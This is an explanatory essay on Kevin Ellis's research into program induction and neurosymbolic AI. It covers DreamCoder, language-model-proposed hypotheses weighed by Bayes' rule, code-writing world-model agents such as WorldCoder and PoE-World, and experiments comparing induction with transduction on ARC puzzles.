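# Kevin Ellis on neurosymbolic AI and pure deep learning

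## The original argument: learning as writing programs

Kevin Ellis is a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies how machines and people learn general rules from a few examples. He earned his doctorate in cognitive science at MIT in 2020, advised by Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, and Armando Solar-Lezama, a specialist in program synthesis. Program synthesis means automatically writing a program that meets a specification, which in Ellis's work is usually a few pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, given that "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T.", a synthesis system should write code that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.".

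This work is part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic structures such as programs or logic. In the rival approach, pure deep learning, a trained neural network produces answers directly, without building, running or checking an explicit program. Both approaches use neural networks, and the dispute is over whether learning should produce code that the learner can run, inspect and reuse, or only a changed state inside a network.

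### From human learning to programs

Ellis set out the argument in a February 2020 talk, whose abstract MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published. Ellis (2020) filled in the middle of it that September in his thesis, *Algorithms for learning to induce programs*. ("Program induction" is his usual name for program synthesis from examples.) Put in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn from modest experience, extend what they learn beyond that experience, hold their knowledge in a form that other people can understand and add to, and do so across a huge range of problems.
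2. Programs, as a way of storing knowledge, have the same properties.
3. Neural networks, together with symbolic and probabilistic methods, can make the search for the right program feasible.
4. So program synthesis will play a role in building machines that learn in a more human-like way.

Ellis's conclusion is modest. He claimed "a role" for programs, called his own systems a small step, and thought machines with all of the abilities in step 1 were surely very far off. A critic can't refute this conclusion by finding one thing that programs do badly, but can dispute how much the programs contribute, which depends on steps 2 and 3.

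Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) argue in *DreamCoder* that programs tend to extrapolate where statistical methods interpolate, and that a few examples are often enough to specify a function. For example, a routine that sorts lists of five numbers by repeatedly taking out the largest will also sort a list of five hundred, because the steps are the same. But infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, and most of them extrapolate incorrectly. The examples alone can't determine which program is right, so the learner needs some prior reason to favour one over another. Whether it can learn from only a few examples depends on where that reason comes from.

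Readability is limited in a similar way. People can inspect source code in a way that they can't inspect a network's weights, but a program hundreds of symbols long, written in very low-level operations, is still hard to understand. Code is readable when it is compositional, meaning that it builds complex ideas by combining simpler reusable parts, and when those parts are ones a person would recognise.

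The claim about range is the weakest. A general-purpose programming language can in principle express any computation, including whatever a mind computes, but that doesn't guarantee that a person or machine can write the program. For example, a definition of "chair" that requires four legs, a seat and a back excludes beanbags and pedestal office chairs, and each fix lets in something that isn't a chair. Early AI researchers faced this problem on a large scale. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) recount in *Neurosymbolic Programming* that researchers spent decades trying to capture the world in rules and logic, and found that such notations handled uncertain or ambiguous knowledge poorly and had no way to process sights and sounds.

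Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, deals with such cases by limiting his model to abstract concepts like "prime numbers less than 30" and leaving out those that depend on perception and action, such as "dog" or "chewing". *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a 2026 survey of concept learning, still proposes programs as a strong candidate for representing concepts of every kind.

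One compromise is to let programs contain neural parts, as Chaudhuri, Ellis and their co-authors do in their definition of a neurosymbolic program. A program about furniture could then call a trained network to recognise the chairs and use ordinary code for everything else. This works as engineering, but its account of what it is to know the concept "chair" depends entirely on the network.

### The case against pure deep learning in 2021

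That survey, of which Ellis was the second of six authors, also lists practical benefits that neurosymbolic programs might have over networks trained end to end. The programs are closer to human-written code, so they are easier to interpret. They are also easier to verify. Checking even simple properties of a deep network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every large case, but for some specialised neurosymbolic models the check only requires analysing a small symbolic part with existing software tools. A person can give the learner an imperfect program to improve, which makes training less erratic. Engineers can reuse a module trained for one task in another, as they would a library function. A short program can sometimes label training data that people would otherwise have to label by hand.

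Chaudhuri and colleagues rightly call these benefits potential. The verification result covers only certain specialised models. Labelling programs help only where somebody can state the rule, which is the same problem as with "chair". Most of the list concerns safety and convenience, and a system could have all of those merits without learning anything like a person does. The claim that bears directly on Ellis's argument is that a programming language restricts what the learner can conclude, and that this restriction leads to better generalisation from less data. Chaudhuri and colleagues were comparing such programs with the networks of the GPT-3 era, which they described as needing very large amounts of data and often failing on inputs even slightly outside their training.

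### Bayes' rule for programs

How does a restriction on the language help a learner generalise? Ellis's answer is Bayesian. For a program ρ and a set of examples x,

P(ρ | x) ∝ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ)

The left side, the posterior, is how credible the program is after the learner has seen the examples. On the right, P(x | ρ) measures how well the program fits the examples, and P(ρ), the prior, is how plausible the program was beforehand. In Ellis's early work, the prior favours programs that need fewer symbols in the chosen language.

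In the Number Game, a cognitive science experiment that Ellis uses in his 2023 paper, participants see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and judge which others belong. Suppose the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, each drawn at random from the members of the concept. Each example then has a probability of 1/50 under a concept with 50 members and 1/7 under a concept with 7. Suppose also that the prior comes from an invented language in which every extra symbol makes a program four times less probable. Three candidate programs in this language need 3, 4 and 8 symbols.

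| Program | Prior | Fit to the four examples | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "n is even" | 1/64 | (1/50)⁴ = 1/6,250,000 | 0.1% |
| "n is a power of two" | 1/256 | (1/7)⁴ = 1/2,401 | 96.3% |
| "n is 2, 8, 16 or 64" | 1/65,536 | (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 | 3.5% |

"Even" is the shortest program, but if it were the rule, it would be a remarkable coincidence that all four examples were powers of two. The bare list fits the examples best, about nine times better than "power of two", but it is too long. "Power of two" scores highest when brevity and fit are multiplied. Four examples are enough to produce this result, and human participants given the same numbers also consistently rate other powers of two as almost certain members.

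If the language had no operation for powers, "power of two" would have to be spelled out with multiplication and a loop, taking 9 symbols instead of 4. Its prior would drop to 1/262,144, and the bare list would beat it by more than 37 to 1. The same learner, with the same examples and the same rule of inference, would then memorise the data. The ability to learn from few examples therefore comes from a language in which the right idea happens to be short, not from programs in general.

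When Ellis took up program synthesis, its main weakness was its reliance on hand-written languages, as he and his co-authors openly acknowledge. Earlier systems nearly always began with a domain-specific language, a small programming language restricted to operations useful for one kind of problem, which an engineer wrote by hand. A critic can reasonably say that the engineer had already done much of the learning.

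### The search problem

A learner with a good language still has to find the program. The thesis names two obstacles. The space of programs is infinite, so the learner needs a strong prior, and even with one, searching that space is generally intractable.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that the work of searching for a program grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions to consider at each step. With 20 options per step, there are 3.2 million candidate programs of five steps, which a computer can check quickly. For programs of 32 steps, there are about 4 × 10⁴¹. Faster hardware helps little, because each extra step multiplies the work by 20.

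But the formula also implies two ways to shrink the search. A learner can cut the depth by acquiring bigger building blocks, so that the same program takes fewer steps. Or it can cut the breadth by learning which functions are worth trying. Suppose it adds 20 new functions that shorten a 32-step program to five steps. The breadth doubles to 40, but only about 100 million candidates remain. If a neural network can then narrow the options at each step from 40 to 5, that number falls to 3,125.

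### How DreamCoder works

DreamCoder, the system Ellis and his co-authors presented in 2020, does both. It receives a set of training tasks, typically 100 to 200 from one domain, and a starting language. It then cycles through three phases, named by loose analogy with waking and sleeping.

In the waking phase, the system tries to solve tasks. A neural network called the recognition model takes the examples for a task and estimates which functions are likely to appear in the solution. The system lists candidate programs from most to least probable under those estimates, runs each on the examples, and keeps up to five of the most credible that work. On input-output tasks, a program either reproduces the examples or fails, so the system ranks the successful programs by the prior alone, which favors programs that are short in the current language.

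In the abstraction phase, called library learning, DreamCoder finds code that recurs across solved problems and saves it as a new reusable function. It judges a new function by compression, adding it if the library and all the solved programs, rewritten to use it, become shorter in total. Recurring code is hard to find because shared structure seldom shows on the surface. In one demonstration, the system had solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number, with clumsy recursive code. The programs shared a visible piece only after both were rewritten into equivalent forms. That piece, which programmers call *map*, applies a function to each element in turn. There were about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings to consider. DreamCoder could represent them all in minutes by using a data structure that stores common sub-parts once, whereas listing them one by one would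 have taken centuries.

The dreaming phase trains the recognition model. A couple of hundred tasks are far too few to train a large neural network, so the system makes its own. It assembles random programs from the current library, runs them to produce new problems, and solves those problems by search, as it does when awake. The network learns to predict the solutions found. Half of its training consists of these "fantasies" and half of replays of real tasks already solved. The system searches for solutions even though it already has the programs that generated the problems, because many different programs do the same thing and the authors wanted the network to concentrate its predictions on a single, simplest version.

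Each phase helps the next. A richer library yields more interesting dreams, which train a better network. The network then solves harder tasks, and the solutions provide new code to compress.

Sorting shows the effect. DreamCoder worked through 109 list-processing tasks, each with 15 input-output examples. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, then used that to find the *n*th largest. After six cycles, it could find a sorting program in under ten minutes. The program uses five function calls and amounts to "take the *n*th largest number, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on". Written in the starting language, the same program needs 32 calls and is almost unreadable. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

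The library does speed up the search, but this comparison somewhat overstates by how much. The ten minutes exclude the time spent learning the library (training in most domains took around a day on 20 to 100 processors), and the 10⁷² years assume a search with no neural guidance, so the library doesn't account for the whole difference. The point about readability needs no such qualification, because both versions are the same program and a person could learn only from the one written with the library.

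### Results, and what they compare

Ellis and his coauthors ran DreamCoder in eight domains: list processing, text editing, drawing with a programmable pen, building towers of toy blocks, describing text patterns such as phone numbers, fitting equations to curves, finding physical laws, and basic recursive programming.

Text editing gives the clearest before-and-after figures. On 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before any learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The best competitor, a solver called CVC4, solved 82.4% under the competition's more generous limits of an hour and eight processors, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under those limits. DreamCoder used a single library it had learned itself, whereas the competition supplied a separate hand-made set of operations for every problem.

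In physics, the system was given numerical data for 60 laws and identities from exam revision sheets. It began with arithmetic and generic list operations, and after eight cycles it had found 93% of them. It built up the vocabulary of vectors and then a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. This was only partly like doing physics, because someone had already picked out the relevant quantities and generated numbers that obey each law, whereas a good part of Newton's work was finding out which quantities mattered. The result does support the claim about compositional reuse, since the system used a pattern it had already learned to express both laws.

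Ellis and his coauthors removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. One version lacked the abstraction phase and could not add to its library, while another lacked the dreaming phase and had no neural network to guide its search. Both solved fewer unseen tasks than the full system. The gap was widest in drawing and tower-building, where the full system came to solve nearly everything and no alternative got past 60%. A variant that saved whole solutions without looking for shared parts also did worse, so remembering past answers isn't enough. DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library had more layers of functions built on other functions (a correlation of 0.79), and runs with the neural network ended up with deeper libraries. This last finding is perhaps the best evidence for step 3 of the argument, since the network was improving the symbolic knowledge as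 well as speeding up the search.

All the systems in these comparisons wrote programs, however, including one that relied heavily on a neural network. The experiments therefore show that a program-writing learner does better with a growing library and a neural guide. They do not show whether it does better than pure deep learning, in which a network gives the answer directly. Ellis's group tested that only later, on the ARC puzzles.

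### What the designers still supplied

DreamCoder was meant to spare engineers from writing a language for each domain. It does much of that work, but it still needed some built-in operations to start with. For lists and text, it began with standard functional programming tools such as *map*. For drawing, it had a pen, loops, and arithmetic on angles and distances. The recognition model also had built-in assumptions, such as an architecture suited to images when the tasks were pictures.

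In one experiment, Ellis and his coauthors gave the system only a minimal set of operations from the 1959 version of Lisp and the ability to define recursive functions, then set it 20 introductory programming exercises. It solved all 20 and, in the process, reinvented *map* and most of the other standard list operations. This took five days on 64 processors, or about a year of processor time.

Ellis and colleagues concluded from this that starting from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, though someone committed to learning from scratch might take it as a proof of concept and ask for more processors. They wrote that children don't start from so little either, since infants seem to begin with some grasp of objects, agents and space. They recommended building in more, and suggested that later systems might start with whole simulation engines or the standard libraries of modern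 programming languages. They therefore accept that the starting language is hand-built but deny that this is a fault. Their position is reasonable, but when designers may put in as much as they like, success on a task is weaker evidence about the learning method, and one has to ask each time how far the starting language already was from the answer.

They were equally open that they had chosen only domains where crisp symbolic solutions exist, and that "much real-world data is far messier".

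By 2023 Ellis was criticising the approach more sharply than most of its opponents did. He wrote that each program-learning model needs its own custom language and, even within that language, either specialised search techniques or "exorbitant compute budgets". He cited DreamCoder as an example of the latter. He thought growing the language and training a network to guide the search had only partly solved the problem, and general-purpose programming languages were still out of scope.

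## Language models as proposers of programs

The 2023 paper in which Ellis made these complaints also offered a way around them. He had a pretrained language model write candidate concepts in English, used a language model again to translate each one into Python, and compared them using Bayes' rule. English and Python replaced DreamCoder's special-purpose languages, and a model already trained on text and code replaced its search network. As in DreamCoder, the learner holds explicit hypotheses, tests them by running them, and weighs them by prior probability and fit to the data.

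Ellis (2025) reported in the abstract of *Mental Programs in Humans and Machines*, a talk at Harvard's Kempner Institute, that natural language explains human learning better than a purpose-built formal language does. But the abstract adds that "LLMs on their own are insufficient", because explaining human inductive reasoning takes extra probabilistic machinery. This claim is about explaining people. A language model could solve every puzzle in these studies without explaining the mistakes people make on them, so evidence about accuracy should be considered separately from evidence about human-likeness.

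### Concepts in plain English

Ellis first tried the method on the Number Game. He gave Codex, a language model trained on source code, the example numbers and an adapted version of the instructions given to human players, and Codex completed a description of the hidden concept. Ellis collected up to about 100 descriptions, threw out duplicates, and ran the Python version of each on every number from 1 to 100 to see which numbers fit. He then used Bayes' rule to weight each description. To predict whether people would accept a number such as 64, the model adds up the weights of the descriptions that include it.

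He tried two priors. One was the probability that a small off-the-shelf language model assigned to the wording. He tuned the other to human ratings, always holding out the ratings he was about to predict.

With 50 to 100 proposals, the tuned version came very close to the eight participants' average ratings. DreamCoder fitted those ratings less well, even with 10,000 hypotheses and training on 100,000 synthetic concepts. When Ellis stated the hypotheses in Python from the start instead of English, the fit dropped sharply, even with a tuned prior. This drop is his most direct evidence that people's sense of which concepts are natural follows language more closely than code, though eight people is a small sample.

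A second test used far more data, from 1,596 people learning 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes. On each turn a participant saw a few shapes, guessed which ones belonged to the concept, and then saw the right answers. Using 100 proposals per turn, Ellis's model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses and came within 3% of their accuracy. The best conventional program learner fitted people's responses slightly less well, even with about a billion search steps and 28 logical operations that the dataset's creator had picked for the purpose.

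Ellis then invented two concepts that nobody had planned for, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", and tested them on 16 new people, who learned both quickly. His model predicted that people would need two turns for the first and four for the second (they needed three for the second). The conventional learner could not learn either one because its 28 operations could not express them, a long-standing weakness of hand-built languages that English doesn't share.

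However, the engineer's hidden contribution has only moved into the text that trained the language model. For the logical concepts, it has also moved into the tuned prior, without which the fit was much worse. Ellis acknowledges that he does not explain how the proposer works or how a person would come to have one. He requires only that its guesses be right often enough that the learner does not have to try millions of others.

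### Revising beliefs one example at a time

The 2023 model handled the order of examples badly. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same examples in a different order, but Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way because it only multiplies numbers together. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Ellis and Tenenbaum, takes up this problem.

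Their learner holds what they call mental programs. Each one, *h*, is an English description paired with Python code, and Bayes' rule gives its credibility after *T* examples *e*:

p(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ p(h) × p(e₁ | h) × … × p(e_T | h)

The description supplies the prior p(h), which favours short wording. The code supplies the other terms, since running it shows whether it reproduces each example. The learner keeps only a small pool of hypotheses and updates it whenever an example arrives:

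1. The language model sees the examples so far and the current pool, and suggests new or revised hypotheses.
2. The learner runs their code on the examples and reweights them with the formula.
3. It resamples the pool, so that strong hypotheses multiply and weak ones drop out.

Statisticians call this family of methods sequential Monte Carlo.

In the sequence 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, every number except 31 is a multiple of three, and all lie between 20 and 40. This example compares only two candidate rules, "multiples of three" and "numbers from 20 to 40". In the number experiments, each extra word in a description divides the prior by about 2.7, so "multiples of three", which is two words shorter, starts 7.4 times more credible. The initial setting was that one example in a hundred is mislabelled, so a number that breaks one rule and fits the other makes the first 99 times less credible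 relative to the second. Since 30 fits both rules, "multiples of three" is still 7.4 times more credible after it. After 31, "numbers from 20 to 40" is about 13 times more credible, and the remaining numbers fit both rules, so that ratio doesn't change.

If 31 comes sixth instead, the sequence is 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39. "Multiples of three" is still favored 7.4 to 1 after five examples, but 31 then shifts the odds to 13 to 1 against it. An ideal learner comparing these two candidates ends with the same odds in both orders.

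People reach different conclusions depending on when they see 31. Those who see it early settle on something like "numbers around 30" and stick with it, while those who see it late settle on multiples of three and ignore 31. The model of Piriyakulkij and colleagues shows the same effect, perhaps because its pool of hypotheses is small. After five multiples of three, most of the surviving hypotheses may be versions of that idea, leaving no rival that 31 would make more likely. People anchored more strongly on the early numbers when they had to memorise three other numbers at the same time. Shrinking the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 also strengthened its anchoring. The model fitted the human data better than one built specially for this experiment, which used a pool of 130.

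The largest test used 250 list-processing algorithms of the kind a person might infer from seeing several lists before and after an operation. It compared the language-model version with a 2024 system by Joshua Rule and colleagues (again including Ellis and Tenenbaum), which searched up to 500,000 programs in a custom language for each new example. With only five proposals, the language-model version was far better at predicting which algorithms people find easy or hard. It also most closely matched people's example-by-example learning curve on 70 of the 100 easier algorithms. The other 30 split about evenly between Rule's system and a variant of the new model that processed all the examples at once.

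The difference between considering five hypotheses and 500,000 is striking, but it doesn't account for computation or prior experience. Each of the five comes from a network already trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. The result makes it more plausible that a person could learn these algorithms while considering only a few ideas, but it doesn't show that the learning as a whole took little computation or experience.

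### Choosing what to test

A learner with several hypotheses can also choose the experiment that would best distinguish them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues score each possible experiment by its expected information gain, meaning how much its result is likely to change the learner's beliefs. Suppose the learner assigns a 50% probability to "contains a red block", 25% to "contains a small red block" and 25% to "all blocks are red". Testing a scene with one small red block would be useless, because it satisfies all three rules. A scene with a large red block beside a blue one satisfies only the first rule, so yes and no are equally likely and the expected information gain is one bit.

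Their test was Zendo, a game in which players try to discover a hidden rule by building scenes out of coloured blocks and learning whether each scene obeys it. Most of the detailed results come from an earlier paper, *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024). Players and models were given seven experiments and then judged eight new scenes. Half of the new scenes obeyed the rule, so guessing would score 4 on average.

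| Player | Scenes judged correctly, out of 8 | Fit to individual human answers (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | – |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 | – |
| Pool of exact rules | 6.55 | −5,210 |
| Pool of fuzzy rules, allowing exceptions | 5.35 | −1,479 |
| Earlier Bayesian model built for Zendo | – | −1,539 |

The most accurate version of the model behaved least like people. People seem to treat rules as mostly true, even in a game where the rules have no exceptions, and only the version with fuzzy rules captured this. Past a certain point, giving the model more compute also made it less like people.

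In the 2024 experiments, the language model was good at suggesting hypotheses, but the improvement in choosing experiments came from the probabilistic method. When the language model chose the experiments by itself, the exact-rule learner scored 4.72, worse than the 5.84 it scored with randomly generated experiments. Choosing from ten candidates by information gain raised the score to 6.55, whether the language model or the random generator had supplied them.

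The 2026 paper extends the idea to asking questions. A shopping assistant that picked questions by information gain found a customer's preferred product more often than one that simply prompted a language model. Python can't easily express whether a shampoo suits a customer's answer, so a language model also judged the fit, replacing code entirely. Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept this and say that some domains may need only language or only code.

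### How far the insufficiency claim goes

This evidence supports Ellis's claim that language models need help, but only for models of a particular age. The main model in the 2026 paper was GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Piriyakulkij and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem before answering. They think human associative learning is closer to the unsupervised pretraining of an ordinary language model than to the heavily supervised later training of a reasoning model. They also say that probabilistic reasoning needs many plausible guesses, whereas developers train reasoning models to produce the single answer that earns the most reward.

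The first reason makes sense in a theory of how people come up with ideas, but it doesn't show how well a reasoning model would match human answers. The second is a prediction that would be easy to test by sampling a reasoning model many times on the 250 algorithms and checking how varied and humanlike its guesses are. Without that test, the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models can do alone. Higher accuracy would not refute the claim about explaining people, though, since the exact-rule learner beat people at Zendo but matched their answers worst of all.

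Piriyakulkij and colleagues suspect the gap has a deeper cause. Training by reward has so far aimed at solving problems, not at probabilistic inference, and written-out reasoning may lack the constraints that make the classic algorithms converge on the right beliefs. But they say it "remains open" whether future language models could learn to imitate sound inference implicitly. If they did, the Bayesian account might still describe what the network does, but engineers would not need to build inference algorithms around it, and there would be no list of hypotheses for people to read.

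They also acknowledge limits to their model. It can't learn anything that its pretrained components don't already capture, and it is unlikely to explain fast judgements that people can't put into words. Its hypotheses need a clear English definition, so the problem with "chair" returns. It also doesn't explain how children become competent adults without anything like a language model's training data, which is a large gap in a theory of learning from modest experience.

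### Agents that write their own simulators

Ellis's group has also used this division of labour for world models, which represent how an environment changes in response to actions. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the language model writes a Python simulator of the environment instead of predicting the effect of each action itself. An ordinary planning algorithm then uses the simulator to choose actions.

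WorldCoder starts with a few random moves, then prompts GPT-4 to write code that predicts what happens next and what earns a reward. If the code gets any recorded move wrong, WorldCoder gives GPT-4 the failures and has it debug the code. The code must also be optimistic, meaning it must predict that some sequence of actions reaches the goal. If an agent has been told to open a door with a key but has never found the key, for example, the code might predict a reward for touching the key. That prediction may be wrong, but acting on it leads the agent to the key it needs.

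Tang and colleagues prove a bound on how long this can take. Let *D* be the largest number of moves in the shortest route between any two states, and *K* the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the rest, given the programs the agent can consider. The agent then reaches its goal within *D* × (*K* + 1) actions. Each wrong simulator leads either to the goal or, within *D* moves, to a counterexample that doesn't follow from earlier observations, and there can be at most *K* of those. The proof assumes that the planner is perfect, the world is predictable, and a correct program is among those the agent can consider.

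In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder learned a working simulator from 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps for levels with two boxes. Tang and colleagues say GPT-4's familiarity with this famous game was almost surely one reason WorldCoder learned so quickly. But familiarity alone was not enough, since the same kind of language model solved only about 15% of basic levels when it chose moves directly. WorldCoder also handled a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. Learning the simulator cost about $15 in language-model calls, and the agent could then keep playing without any more calls. In a simulated household, WorldCoder wrote more than 250 lines of code covering fridges, stoves and cupboards, but it made no progress there without the optimism rule.

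WorldCoder lacks two parts of Ellis's earlier programme. It has no posterior, because it accepts a simulator only if the simulator explains every observation, and otherwise repairs it. It also builds no library and reuses knowledge only by editing old code, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation.

Probabilities return in PoE-World, which Ndea's podcast *Abstract Synthesis* traces back to the group's work on learning concepts through experiments. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single simulator with hundreds of tiny programs, or experts, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". They combine them by multiplication:

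p(next state | history) ∝ p₁(next state | history)^θ₁ × p₂(next state | history)^θ₂ × …

A language model writes the experts, standard optimisation sets their weights θ, and experts with very low weights are deleted. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that the player moves left and a 10% chance that he stands still, and another gives the reverse. With weights of 2 and 1, moving left scores 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 and standing still scores 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, so the combined forecast is 90% for moving left. An expert that doesn't address a question gives every outcome equal probability, which leaves the forecast unchanged. Optimisation can therefore reduce a bad expert's influence while the others keep working, whereas a bug in WorldCoder's single program can break the whole simulator.

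Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with extra or rearranged objects. The agent first saw less than a minute of play, which included no successes in Montezuma's Revenge. It then practiced for at most 3,000 steps.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
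| Language model choosing actions | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much faster than its rivals, but it was not good at Pong. Its score of −12.3 means losing by about 12 points in a game to 21, and the reinforcement learner won easily when given 20 million steps. The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for collecting one key, which the planner did in five of nine attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to the reinforcement learner, which had neither the demonstration nor a language model's background knowledge.

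For Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World wrote a program of more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder wrote one of fewer than 100, in which the player could fly. PoE-World's program was clearly the better simulator, but it predicted the next scene exactly in only 31% of randomly chosen test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's. Both systems learned from object positions supplied by an object detector, not from pixels. The researchers tested only two games because they had to repair the detector by hand for each one.

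Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that splitting knowledge into parts is separate from writing it as code, since a program can be a single indivisible piece and engineers can build neural networks out of modules. PoE-World and WorldCoder both write Python, so PoE-World's advantage is evidence for compositionality rather than for using programs.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which Ellis also co-authored, extends the comparison to stronger language models. It had 517 people and three frontier models explore unfamiliar environments without any reward, then tested what they had learned. People did better, and extra computing helped the models in only some environments.

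*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), on which Ellis is fifth of six authors, reports the widest gap so far between writing a simulator and playing directly. Its agent writes a program that imitates an unknown game, and may use the program only if it reproduces everything that has happened so far. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the latest edition of François Chollet's ARC benchmark, the agent scored 93.3, while the same language model playing directly scored 7.8. This is strong evidence that a recent model still gains a great deal from software built around it. It is harder to say how much of the gain is due to the simulator, because Prime Agent, a different system using the same language model, scored 78.3.

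Twin also needed a lot of computation, using between 5 million and 625 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per game. Its worst score was 32.7, in a game where a hidden countdown on one level meant it had to use the real game to test each guess about the right order of moves. It spent 647 of its 701 actions on that level. *OPINE-World* (2026), a rival system that also writes its world models as programs, scored 84.0 on the same game.

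## Explicit programs against direct neural prediction

The experiments so far don't show how much writing an explicit program contributes by itself. A fair test needs two learners that differ only in whether they write a program. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) came close to building such a pair in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, and tested it on ARC. Ellis was one of the study's three senior authors.

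### The puzzles and the two methods

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe the original format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce its output with every cell correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, but solving it takes only ideas that small children already have, such as objects, simple shapes and counting.

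In one puzzle, three-by-three grids of black and grey cells expand to six-by-six grids. Each black cell becomes a two-by-two black block, and each grey cell becomes a two-by-two checkerboard of blue and red.

Write x₁, …, x_K for the example inputs, y₁, …, y_K for their outputs, and x* for the new input. Li and colleagues compare two ways of finding the answer y*:

- **Induction** first finds a function f that explains the examples, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for each of them, and then answers y* = f(x*).
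- **Transduction** predicts y* directly from the examples and x*, without constructing any f.

On the black-and-grey puzzle, induction would write a short Python function that loops over the cells and run it on the new grid. Transduction would output the 36 colours of the answer, one after another.

### One network, two kinds of output

Li and colleagues started both learners from the same language model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Using the same synthetic puzzles for both, they trained one copy to give high probability to the correct program and the other to do the same for the correct output grid.

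Those puzzles came from 100 hand-written Python programs, later 160. Each had an English description, a function that solves one of ARC's public training puzzles, and a second function that generates random inputs for it. Each puzzle needs its own input generator because a grid that suits one rule is usually useless for another. A rule about filling enclosed areas, for example, needs grids that contain them. A language model combined the descriptions into new ones and wrote code for each, using the most similar hand-written programs as a guide. Running that code produced the grids. The first comparisons used 100,000 of these puzzles, and the largest training set had 400,000.

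The two learners were trained somewhat differently. In the smaller experiments, Li and colleagues retrained all of the transduction model's weights but only a small set of added weights for induction. The largest training set also included 100,000 examples used only for transduction. Even so, this comparison is much closer than any of the earlier ones.

### Checking an answer

An induction model can write thousands of programs, run them all on the examples and discard those that fail. This test shows when the model has found a plausible answer, and the model scores higher if it can sample more programs.

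About 9% of the sampled programs that reproduced every example still got the new grid wrong. On roughly half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the programs that reproduced the examples were right, so a majority vote would fix the mistake. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reports programs that reproduced the examples by measuring the input grid and returning a memorised output, though a simple filter can catch these by searching the code for the example outputs.

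Transduction always gives an answer, but it produces no function that could be run on the examples to check that answer. Li and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in an ensemble that uses induction when some program fits all the examples, and transduction otherwise.

A transduction network can still learn from the examples through test-time training, which adjusts its weights on the new puzzles before it answers them. The procedure hides the output of one example, trains the network to predict it from the others, and repeats this with recoloured and rotated copies. It never uses the true answer to the test. Li and colleagues also added reranking, which runs the network on several recoloured or flipped versions of a puzzle, converts the answers back, and ranks the most frequent answer first.

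### The scores

These are the percentages of puzzles each method solved within two attempts. All rows except the last are for ARC's 400 public validation puzzles.

| Version | Induction | Transduction | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07 | 13.50 | 19.50 |
| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78 | 15.25 | 26.50 |
| 400,000 puzzles, with test-time training and reranking for transduction | 38.00 | 43.00 | 56.75 |
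| Scaled-down version | 14 | 32.25 | 36.5 |
| Scaled-down version, private test | 4 | 18 | 19 |

The average person solves 60.2% and the best person about 98%. Transduction leads in the third row because of the extra work at test time. Without that work, it scored 29%.

In the 100,000-puzzle experiments, induction and transduction mostly solved different puzzles. Two networks that start training from different random weights will always solve somewhat different puzzles, so Li and colleagues tested whether chance explained the result by training many networks of each kind from different random starts. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but the successes of induction networks were not correlated with those of transduction networks. This is the most convincing part of the study because it shows that some puzzles suit one method better than the other.

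On the private test, induction's score fell to 4%, and combining it with transduction added only one point. The competition limited computing power, so Li and colleagues had dropped test-time training and cut the number of sampled programs from 20,000 to fewer than 400 per puzzle. Even with a trained network proposing the programs, induction needed thousands of guesses per puzzle to do well.

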